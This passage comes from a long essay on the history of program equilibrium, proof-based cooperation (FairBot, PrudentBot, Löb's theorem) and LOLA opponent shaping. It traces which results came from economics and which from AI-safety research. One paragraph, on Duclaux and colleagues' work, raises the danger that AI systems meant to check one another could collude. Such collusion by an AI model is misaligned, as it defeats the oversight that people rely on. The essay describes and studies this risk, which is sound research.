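No equilibrium of this game can give either player less than 1, because a player can guarantee that much by submitting a program that always defects. Any achievable pair of payoffs above that floor can be an equilibrium outcome, however, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players should choose. Suppose Player 1 submits the program above and Player 2 submits its mirror image, which would give Player 2 the 2.25 if both players submitted it. Because the texts differ, both programs defect and each player gets 1. This kind of cooperation depends on the players agreeing beforehand on the exact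 text, including the spaces.

### What Tennenholtz knew

Tennenholtz's draft mentions "Howard and Danielson", but this Howard is almost certainly Nigel Howard, not the J. V. Howard who wrote the 1988 article. For an overview of their work, a footnote refers readers to the section on transparent players in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2001, and still in 2003, the only Howard in that section was Nigel Howard, who in the early 1970s had studied strategies that respond to the opponent's strategy and had arranged them in an endless hierarchy to avoid circularity. A reference to J. V. Howard appears only in a later version of the entry.

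The sixteen references in Tennenholtz's draft do not include McAfee, J. V. Howard, Binmore or Anderlini. A catalog record of the published article lists six titles that are also in the draft and two works it does not identify, so he could conceivably have added a reference to one of them before publication. But he also writes that his paper makes a "totally different connection" between computing and game theory, which would be odd if he had known of a sixteen-year-old article containing the same program.

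The case for independence has two weak points. First, Tennenholtz had evidently seen the encyclopedia's account of Danielson by the time he finished the draft. Danielson's agents are programs that let other programs read and execute them, which is most of the idea of a program game, though the account has neither the self-comparing program nor the theorem. Tennenholtz cites the encyclopedia near the end of the paper, so the reference may have been an afterthought. Second, he could have come across the self-recognizing program in Rubinstein's book, though he cites one of Rubinstein's earlier articles and not the book.

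Tennenholtz still probably invented the self-comparing program independently, because he documents another route to it through von Neumann. It is unknown whether he came up with the broader idea of mutually readable programs without Danielson. There is better evidence that Howard worked independently of McAfee, since Howard reports that he discovered McAfee's article only as his own was about to be printed.

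Overlooking Howard was normal. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credited the concept to Tennenholtz alone in a 2010 version of their paper *Program Equilibrium*. By the time the journal version appeared online in 2011, they had found Howard's 1988 article, and they credited him with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalizing it further. Until then, there had been two separate literatures within economics and computer science, one citing Howard and the other Tennenholtz.

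### Commitment devices

Tennenholtz admitted in a footnote that his theorem does not cover mixtures of outcomes. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), filled this gap for games with two players. The paper replaced one they had presented in 2004, and it reached a journal in 2010. One of their examples is a market in which a firm earns far more if it enters alone:

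| | Other enters | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The fair solution is to toss a coin and let the winner enter alone, which gives each firm 5 on average. Programs that randomize independently cannot do this. If each enters with probability *q*, each firm's expected payoff is 10*q* − 9*q*², which is at most about 2.78.

Their solution is a *jointly controlled lottery*, in which the players produce one random result together. In a simplified version, each player writes a random 0 or 1 into the program. If the digits match, Player 1 enters, and if they differ, Player 2 does. If one player picks at random, the digits match half the time whatever the other picks, so neither can change the odds. If a player submits any other kind of program, the rival enters and that player gets at most 1. In the actual construction, the players choose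 numbers between 0 and 1, which allows any mixture of outcomes that leaves both players at or above their floor.

Kalai and colleagues also dropped the requirement that players submit programs. A *commitment device* can be anything that responds in a definite way to the other player's device, such as a contract, a newspaper advertisement or a lawyer, but it must not respond to the other player's final action. They imagine two shops that both advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of final prices can satisfy both promises, but if each shop undercuts only the other's advertised price, both sell at $450.

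Kalai and colleagues' devices are also voluntary. A player may ignore them and play the original game, in which case the other player's device cannot respond to the action that player picks. Tennenholtz's game requires everyone to submit a readable program, which would be difficult for a firm or a government. Kalai and colleagues showed that cooperation is possible without this requirement.

### Later versions

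Tennenholtz's ban on loops excludes most real programs. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program but multiplies its owner's payoff by δ<sup>*t*</sup>, where *t* is the number of steps the program takes and δ is slightly below 1. The owner of a program that never stops gets nothing. The agreed program can therefore simulate an unfamiliar opponent. Nobody gains by submitting a program that runs forever, because the simulation would then run forever too and both players would get nothing.

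This gives an equilibrium even to some games that have no Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number, the larger number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. Whatever one player does, the other can gain by naming something larger. In Fortnow's version, both players submit the same program, which names 1 if the opponent also submitted it, and otherwise simulates the opponent and names a number one higher. The players tie and get almost $50 each, and anyone who deviates gets nothing.

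Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes applied the same idea to contracts that refer to one another. In Fortnow's description, each player submits a logical formula that takes the Gödel number of the other player's formula as input. Their results resemble those of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues, and extend to more than two players. Their paper appeared in 2012, but Fortnow cited the manuscript in 2008.

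Van der Hoek and colleagues worked on Howard's problem with the extra spaces. Ideally, a program would cooperate with any program that behaves as it does, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. The researchers therefore use a much simpler language, in which a strategy is a small decision tree and each branch has a condition on what the other players do. A player can then express "I will cooperate if he will" directly, and two programs with different texts can cooperate. The conditions can be circular, so they look for *coherent* outcomes, in which every move satisfies the conditions attached to it. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

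### Programmers and programs

The players in all of these models are the people who submit the programs, and their choices have ordinary causal effects. Player 2's choice changes the text that Player 1's program reads, and so changes what that program does. A causal decision theorist who expects the other player to submit CliqueBot will submit it too, because doing so yields a payoff of 2 and any other program yields at most 1. The proof doesn't require the two programmers to think alike. One could have found the program in a textbook and the other by trial and error.

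Logical dependence is supposed to explain cooperation even when one player's choice has no causal effect on the other's, as with an exact copy that reads nothing before it moves. Program equilibrium gives no reason to cooperate in that case. If programs cannot read each other, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action or a probability of cooperating, and defecting is dominant again.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because two CliqueBots happen to be copies of each other. But the matching text is only a signal to cooperate, and other signals work just as well. Howard pointed out that one could write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. Kalai and colleagues give a divorce example in which a "flexible" lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive toward everyone else. Two flexible lawyers cooperate without any source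 code or any need to reason in the same way.

Howard's article contains a version of Newcomb's problem. He imagines a program on a fast computer that forecasts what a program on a slow computer will do and then makes the same move. The slow program does best to cooperate, even though defecting is dominant in the original game. This needs no new decision theory if the person choosing is the slow program's programmer, who writes it before the forecast is made and so determines the forecast.

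The difficulty that safety decision theory addresses arises only when the program is treated as the decision-maker. If a CliqueBot could reconsider after finding a match, it would earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting, because its opponent is about to cooperate. The Stanford entry raises the same doubt about transparent players: why expect anyone to carry out an intention "if there is benefit in ignoring it"? Economists rule out reconsideration by assuming that a submitted program runs as written. Safety researchers ask what an agent that can reconsider ought to do, a question program equilibrium was never meant to answer.

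### The verdict on origin

McAfee's and Howard's work came too early to descend from safety decision theory. The dates are slightly less decisive for Tennenholtz, because MIRI's predecessor existed in 2004 and Yudkowsky's ideas circulated before he published them. But Tennenholtz names a different source for his central idea, and the program he used had been in print since 1988. Kalai and colleagues presented the first version of their work in the same year as Tennenholtz's article, and took their problem from him and from an older literature on commitment. Fortnow's paper is dated December 2008, two months before LessWrong opened, and starts from Tennenholtz's model.

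Only van der Hoek and colleagues wrote late enough to have read LessWrong. It could have influenced their work, but no evidence suggests that it did. They present their work as an extension of Tennenholtz's, and their method comes from an established technique for checking software. If there was any borrowing between the two traditions over the founding results, the safety researchers borrowed from economics and computer science.

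## Cooperation by proof: what safety researchers added to program equilibrium

Howard knew in 1988 that a few extra spaces could stop two copies of his program from cooperating, because their texts had to match. People on LessWrong encountered much the same problem in 2009, apparently without having heard of him, and eventually made considerably more progress on it. Their programs search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, so the texts can differ. This proof-based approach is the part of the study of program games most likely to descend from safety decision theory.

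### The trouble with matching texts

If one programmer writes CliqueBot in Python and another writes it in Java, the two programs defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but then someone has to do all the reasoning in advance. CliqueBot could also run the opponent's program to see what it does, but two programs that both try this never finish. Van der Hoek and colleagues avoided this by looking for coherent outcomes. But as Barasz and colleagues point out, there may be several coherent outcomes or none, so the method doesn't always determine what a program should do.

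### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every program has a Gödel number, so PA can express statements about what programs do and can prove many of them.

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates, so no opponent can exploit it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

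It is much harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation would fit that rule, but so, it seems, would mutual defection. The natural guess is that each program waits for the other, finds nothing and defects. That guess is wrong because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Write □*S* for the statement that PA proves *S*. Löb's theorem is then:

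*If PA proves "□S → S", then PA proves S.*

"□*S* → *S*" means only that if PA proves *S*, then *S* is true. Anyone who trusts PA believes this about every statement, but surprisingly, by Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only about statements that it can prove anyway. If *S* is "0 = 1", then "□*S* → *S*" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove that unless it also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

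The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference that lets CliqueBot recognize its own text:

1. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if PA proves *L*, then *S*".
2. If PA proves *L*, it also proves that it proves *L*. Combining this with what *L* states, it proves *S*. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □*L* → □*S*.
3. By assumption, PA proves □*S* → *S*. It therefore proves □*L* → *S*.
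4. That last statement is equivalent to *L*, so PA has proved *L*, and it can prove that it has.
5. From □*L* and □*L* → *S*, PA proves *S*.

The proof that FairBot cooperates with itself is then very short. Let *S* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When the opponent is FairBot, the statement FairBot tries to prove is *S* itself.
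2. PA can therefore prove □*S* → *S* simply from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *S*.
4. Since there is a proof of *S*, both FairBots cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues also prove that two FairBots with different texts cooperate. Let *A* be "the first cooperates with the second", and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first". From the two programs, PA can prove □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. If PA proves "*A* and *B*", it proves each separately, so PA can prove □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). Löb's theorem then gives "*A* and *B*". The Python programmer and the Java programmer can therefore cooperate having agreed only on the rule. The two programs can also use different proof systems, within limits.

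Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate and defects only if it finds none. A reversed program would cooperate by default and defect only if it could prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same proof with the moves swapped, even though the program sounds friendlier than FairBot.

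Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium, because a player could get more than 2 only by submitting a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, and no such program exists. CliqueBot already gave both players 2, and Tennenholtz's theorem covers many other outcomes, but FairBot achieves mutual cooperation with a much wider range of opponents.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, because many things that are not agents can play the part of CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus that could have mutated and made you much sicker, but didn't. Cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting your friends, which few people would feel obliged to do.

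PrudentBot is their repair. It cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but only because of the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, it could not even cooperate with itself.

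The table shows what each program does against various opponents.

| | A rewritten copy of itself | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*, whose moves depend only on what is provable about their opponents' moves. Provability logic, which studies statements such as □*S*, gives a quick way to work out what two modal agents will do without searching through proofs. Two of the paper's six authors wrote a program that does this.

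The reference to DefectBot, or something like it, is unavoidable. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with the agent, so it cannot tell them apart.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" could not show that PrudentBot is the best modal agent, and it is not clear what "best" would mean, since one can always write a program that punishes a particular opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards the behavior that PrudentBot avoids. The paper answers "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because a perfectly reliable exchange of source code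 is so artificial.

### From forum posts to a paper

Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on LessWrong as cousin_it, took the first step in *Reformalizing PD* (2009), which imagines a tournament between programs that can read each other's code. His program cooperates if the opponent's text begins with the same passage as its own, and otherwise follows whatever strategy its author chose. This is close to Howard's suggestion that programs should compare only the part that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither Slepnev nor the people who commented seem to have known of it.

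A program close to FairBot came a year later, in Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). It looked for a proof that it and its opponent would make the same move, a slightly different condition from FairBot's. Slepnev described it as a formal version of a strategy Yudkowsky had proposed, which was roughly to cooperate if and only if you expect the opponent to cooperate if and only if you do. He wrote that the strategy had so far worked only by quining, and he wanted it to work between very different programs, such as an AI built by humans and one built by aliens. He had been studying the logic for four days and warned that his proof was probably wrong. Readers, apparently including Wei Dai, worked through it in the comments, and Slepnev put the details on his Cousin it page on the LessWrong wiki.

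By May 2012 Slepnev was turning this into an academic paper. The first theorem in his draft, *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012), is that two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. He gave no source for it, although McAfee's article had appeared 28 years earlier. One commenter suggested that the folk theorem for repeated games should also hold for one-shot games in which programs read each other. Slepnev replied that he had this result too, although a LessWrong user had since found that it failed for more than two players. Tennenholtz had published such a theorem for any number of players in 2004.

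Slepnev discovered the economics literature by accident, when he came across Fortnow's paper while looking for something else. He had searched for earlier work before and had asked the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire to search too, but neither had used the right keywords. Slepnev's *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* (2012) lists the papers by Tennenholtz, Fortnow, and Peters and Szentes, which he had found about a month before. He admitted to "a mini-crisis of faith". A comment from October 21, 2012 links to the post, so he probably made the discovery that summer.

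This is unusually good evidence of independent invention. Slepnev had written the idea down three years before he found the economists' version, and he described the failed searches in public. Howard and LessWrong's readers knew Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, so both lines of work drew on the argument for cooperating with someone who thinks as you do, but Hofstadter's column did not contain the program.

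The dates also show that FairBot did not begin as an extension of Tennenholtz's work. Someone who reads only the 2014 paper could easily think it did, because the introduction discusses Rapoport, Binmore, Howard, McAfee, Tennenholtz and then the defects of CliqueBot before introducing FairBot. That order is a sensible way to explain the idea, but it does not reflect how the idea developed.

The paper came out of a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), the LessWrong post that announced the paper, LaVictoire writes that the project "had its genesis in ideas about formalizations of decision theory" from the forum. He names Slepnev's 2010 post as the source of FairBot and links to more than a dozen other posts. One of them describes his own earlier program, Masquerade, which did almost everything PrudentBot does but couldn't cooperate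 with the original FairBot. The group found PrudentBot only after two of the authors had written their program for computing outcomes.

Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself and print it with his permission. They also write that "philosophical alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory" inspired the project, citing Drescher's book and a paper by Alex Altair on Newcomb-like problems. Twelve of their twenty references are to game theory, mostly about players as programs, and four are to mathematical logic. Yudkowsky was one of the authors, and the acknowledgments thank Wei Dai. But neither timeless nor updateless decision theory appears in the reference list, so a count of citations would badly understate their influence on the paper.

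### Proofs of limited length

Nobody could run FairBot as described so far, because its search never ends when no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged this and treated their agents as formulas of arithmetic instead of working programs. They expected no trouble with more realistic versions, since limited forms of Löb's theorem were "well-known among logicians".

Andrew Critch studied cooperation by proof under limited computation in a 2016 paper that became *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). His FairBot searches every possible proof of up to *k* characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Critch proved that two such programs cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, although one would expect both to reach the limit and defect. He credited Barasz, LaVictoire and their co-authors with making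 this result seem plausible, and contrasted FairBot with Tennenholtz's and Fortnow's programs, which test whether two texts are equal.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proof searches. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, could not tell whether existing logic was enough to give every modal agent a version with limited proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain the difficulty. PrudentBot has to confirm that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and an opponent like FairBot does so only because its own proof search has failed. A proof that a search of length *k* fails may be longer than *k*. The original PrudentBot could use PA+1, but a program with limited time can only extend its search, and how far it must do so is an open problem in logic.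 Barasz and colleagues may still be right that suitable limits exist, though they could be enormous.

### Simulation with random stopping

Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that can cooperate without proving anything about its opponent. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally. Each level above then copies that move, so both programs always end up cooperating. If ε is 0.05, this takes about 20 levels on average.

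The price is that an opponent can exploit the program slightly. Suppose that the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability *r*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*r*. With Howard's payoffs, the other player can expect

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*r*.

If ε is below one half, this payoff is highest when *r* is 1, which gives 2. A player who always defects gets 1.1 if ε is 0.05. So two copies of the program are in equilibrium.

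FairBot solves Oesterheld's problem of how to cooperate with programs whose text differs from one's own. He has since proved that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other. It's less clear where the random stopping in his program came from. Slepnev's 2009 post had a second scenario, in which programs could run but not read each other, and it already used random numbers to keep simulations from going on forever. In 2013 a participant in a LessWrong tournament for such programs posted a "MimicBot" that works almost exactly like Oesterheld's program. Oesterheld had heard of that tournament by 2026, when he named it on AXRP. Descent is therefore possible, but he could easily have come up with the idea alone, since it is a natural way to stop an endless loop.

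Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the method in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Oesterheld's program didn't work in general for three or more players, and even with two it reached only some of the possible outcomes. Their version has its own folk theorem if the programs share a source of random numbers. They also proved that without such a source, simulation cannot produce every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, the economics result they used as a benchmark.

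Oesterheld argued that simulating an opponent takes less computation than proving things about it. Critch and colleagues replied that a program can also search for proofs efficiently if it tries the most useful hypotheses first. In practice, people may neither simulate nor search for proofs. Filan recalled on AXRP that many contestants in a more recent tournament on the forecasting site Manifold wrote programs that cooperated if the opponent's code contained a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you". He didn't think this quite made sense, but thought such tricks might be better than nothing when computing time is short.

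### Open-source game theory

By 2022, Critch and colleagues, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, were using a new name for the field, "open-source game theory". They also renamed Critch's limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and called its reverse CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection".

Against DefectBot, a CUPOD limited to proofs of ten characters cooperates, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Critch and colleagues argue that if experts cannot predict what two simple programs will do, it makes little sense to assume that the programs' designers are in equilibrium, so they want to study the programs first. They start from the work of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues, and take the use of Löb's theorem from LaVictoire, Barasz and their co-authors.

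One of their ten open problems was what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues solved it, for a particular proof system, with a neat argument:

1. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC turns it into CUPOD, and the reverse.
2. In their proof system the two moves play symmetrical roles, so the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.
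3. When the two programs meet, DUPOC therefore finds its proof exactly when CUPOD finds its own. If both find one, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects, and if neither does, it is the other way round.
4. No program can exploit DUPOC, which rules out the first case.

So DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. A computer has checked this proof and those of the paper's other theorems.

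Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player could switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, only the ordinary game's equilibria remain. In their experiments with eight programs, three of them from the 2013 LessWrong tournament, more transparency generally led to more cooperation. They see this as a danger because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude, cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the rest of us would want them to defect.

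Todorov, ten Napel and Müller's *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) replaces programs with adjustable numbers, like those in a neural network. Raising a player's number makes that player more likely to cooperate, and raises the opponent's chance of cooperating γ times as much. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so selfish learners starting from even odds move toward cooperation if γ is above one half. When the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, they did not reliably find the cooperative solution unless they started near it.

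This paper cites both Tennenholtz and the work on Löb's theorem, but it uses no proofs about programs. It relies on the idea that a player's behavior can depend on its opponent's inner workings, which was already available from economics, so the paper would probably look much the same if FairBot had never existed.

### Did it take decision theory, or only logic?

FairBot's mathematics does not depend on decision theory from AI safety. The proof needs only Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. FairBot doesn't weigh payoffs or consider what would happen if its decision function returned something else, so it isn't really a decision theory. LaVictoire wrote in 2013 that he hoped for "an actual implementation" of timeless or updateless decision theory in this setting, which implies that FairBot and PrudentBot were not implementations of either. An ordinary causal decision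 theorist can also submit FairBot, for the same reason as with CliqueBot.

Economists could therefore have found FairBot. Binmore and Anderlini were already using Gödel numbers, and Howard had stated the problem that FairBot solves. Yet nobody in that literature seems to have applied Löb's theorem to that problem in the 26 years between McAfee's article and Slepnev's post. Safety researchers had more reason to look, because they expected AI systems with very different designs to meet, and a theory that recommends cooperating with exact copies is of little use then. Slepnev set out to make one of Yudkowsky's strategies precise, and Löb's theorem turned out to be the way to do it.

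The program game, the concept of program equilibrium and CliqueBot all come from economics and computer science, although LessWrong users reinvented CliqueBot. FairBot and PrudentBot are new. Dated posts, a draft and first-hand accounts of how the idea developed establish that both bots descend from safety decision theory, and Slepnev could not have written his post without Yudkowsky's strategy. The 2014 paper combines this work with the economists' literature.

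But this is mostly descent within the safety community. The paper came from a MIRI workshop, and whether outsiders took up the idea matters more for the influence claim. The two 2026 papers have nine authors in total, and eight list EuroSafeAI or Safe AI Netherlands, both AI safety organizations, among their affiliations. The exception is Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Todorov and colleagues also thank Davide Grossi of the University of Groningen for introducing them to computational game theory.

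## Opponent shaping: its sources in multi-agent learning

The programs in a program game stay the same once their owners have submitted them, but most AI agents change as they learn by trial and error. What one agent learns depends partly on how the others behave while it is learning. In opponent shaping, an agent uses its own behavior to influence what the others learn.

Most research on opponent shaping goes back to a 2017 method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). LOLA's documented sources are all in machine learning and game theory. It could still descend from safety decision theory, since LessWrong was eight years old by then and LOLA's inventors thank someone who co-wrote the FairBot paper.

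### The naive learner

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) starts from a "naive learner", an agent that treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. Each agent's policy, its rule for choosing moves, is a list of adjustable numbers, *θ*<sub>1</sub> for Agent 1 and *θ*<sub>2</sub> for Agent 2. *V*<sub>1</sub>(*θ*<sub>1</sub>, *θ*<sub>2</sub>) is Agent 1's expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The gradient ∇<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> gives, for each of Agent 1's numbers, how fast that reward would rise if the number were increased a little.

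A naive learner repeatedly takes a small step uphill:

*θ*<sub>1</sub> ← *θ*<sub>1</sub> + *δ* ∇<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>

Here *δ* is the step size. Agent 2 does the same with its own reward. Neither agent accounts for the other's coming update, so each improves its play against a policy that will soon be out of date.

### The LOLA update

A LOLA agent looks one step ahead. Its update comes from the following steps:

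1. Instead of its present reward, Agent 1 tries to increase *V*<sub>1</sub>(*θ*<sub>1</sub>, *θ*<sub>2</sub> + Δ*θ*<sub>2</sub>), the reward it can expect after Agent 2's next learning step, Δ*θ*<sub>2</sub>.
2. It assumes that Agent 2 is a naive learner with step size *η*, so Δ*θ*<sub>2</sub> = *η* ∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>. This step depends on *θ*<sub>1</sub>, because what Agent 2 learns depends on how Agent 1 plays.
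3. If the step is small, the new reward is approximately *V*<sub>1</sub> + Δ*θ*<sub>2</sub> · ∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>.
4. Agent 1 now asks how this changes with *θ*<sub>1</sub>. The first part gives the naive gradient again. The product gives two more terms, one for the change in Δ*θ*<sub>2</sub> and one for the change in ∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>. Foerster's group kept only the former, since they were interested in how an agent can influence the other's learning.

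The result is:

*θ*<sub>1</sub> ← *θ*<sub>1</sub> + *δ* ∇<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> + *δη* (∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>T</sup> ∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>

The last term is the only difference between LOLA and naive learning. It is the product of ∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>, which is how much Agent 1 would gain from each possible change in Agent 2's policy, and the second derivative ∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>, which is how a change in Agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which Agent 2 learns. Agent 1 therefore moves toward policies that lead Agent 2 to learn behavior that benefits Agent 1.

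A small example with Howard's payoffs shows how this can lead to cooperation. Agent 2 cooperates in each round with probability *y*. If it does, Agent 1 cooperates in the next round with probability *x*, and if it defects, Agent 1 defects too. Over many rounds, Agent 1 cooperates a fraction *xy* of the time. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the average payoffs per round are:

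*V*<sub>1</sub> = 1 + 2*y* − *xy*

*V*<sub>2</sub> = 1 + 2*xy* − *y*

Let *x* and *y* both start at one half. Raising *x* lowers Agent 1's payoff at a rate of *y*, or 0.5. A naive Agent 1 follows only this slope, so it returns fewer favors. A LOLA agent also accounts for its effect on Agent 2's slope, which is 2*x* − 1. Raising *x* increases that slope at a rate of 2, and Agent 1 gains 2 − *x*, or 1.5, for each unit increase in *y*. Multiplying these two rates by *η* gives the extra term, 3*η*. If *η* is above 1/6, this term outweighs the 0.5 loss, and Agent 1 returns more favors. Once *x* is above one half, Agent 2's slope is positive, so even a naive Agent 2 learns to cooperate.

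### What the agents learned

In the main experiment, two agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, which are Howard's payoffs minus 3. Each agent remembered only the previous round, so its policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. Foerster and colleagues ran the training fifty times. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for constant cooperation, and they mostly learned tit-for-tat.

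These agents could calculate their gradients exactly. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, as most learning systems do, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs.

The researchers also asked whether an agent would gain by switching to a different learning rule. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. In the table, the first number is the row agent's average payoff.

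| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Against a naive learner, switching from naive learning to LOLA raises an agent's payoff from −1.99 to −1.28. Against a LOLA agent, the same switch raises the payoff from −1.54 to −1.04, but switching again to second-order LOLA lowers it to −1.17. Two LOLA agents are therefore in equilibrium if these three rules are the only options, but Foerster's group left open whether an opponent that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

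The Coin Game is a harder test. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. If both agents pick up every coin they can, they average zero points. The policies were neural networks. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of color, while about 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own color.

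All these LOLA agents had direct access to the other agent's parameters, which is a strong assumption. In another version, each agent estimated the other's parameters by observing how the other behaved. The share of own-color coins then fell to about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent that indiscriminate play would produce.

### Where the method came from

The mathematics of naive learning is older than LOLA. In 2000 Satinder Singh, Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour analyzed two players who each follow their own gradient in a game with two moves per player. They proved that the players' strategies may circle forever, but that their average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium. LOLA's inventors do not cite that article, though they cite a 2010 paper by Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser that builds on it.

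Zhang and Lesser's agents predict the opponent's next learning step and adapt to the resulting policy. LOLA agents do this too, but they also try to influence that step, which Zhang and Lesser's agents treat as fixed. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, named the older method LookAhead and compared it with LOLA. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LookAhead agents mostly defected, while LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. In the example above, LookAhead makes no difference at the starting point, so Agent 1 returns fewer favors, as a naive learner would.

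The other half of LOLA, calculating how an agent's choices change its opponent's learning step, had a precedent in image generation. A generative adversarial network pairs a neural network that produces fake images with one trained to detect them. In 2016 Luke Metz and colleagues trained the first network by differentiating through several future learning steps of the second. Foerster and colleagues call this a similar idea, though it needed a loss function that could be differentiated end to end, which agents learning by trial and error generally don't have.

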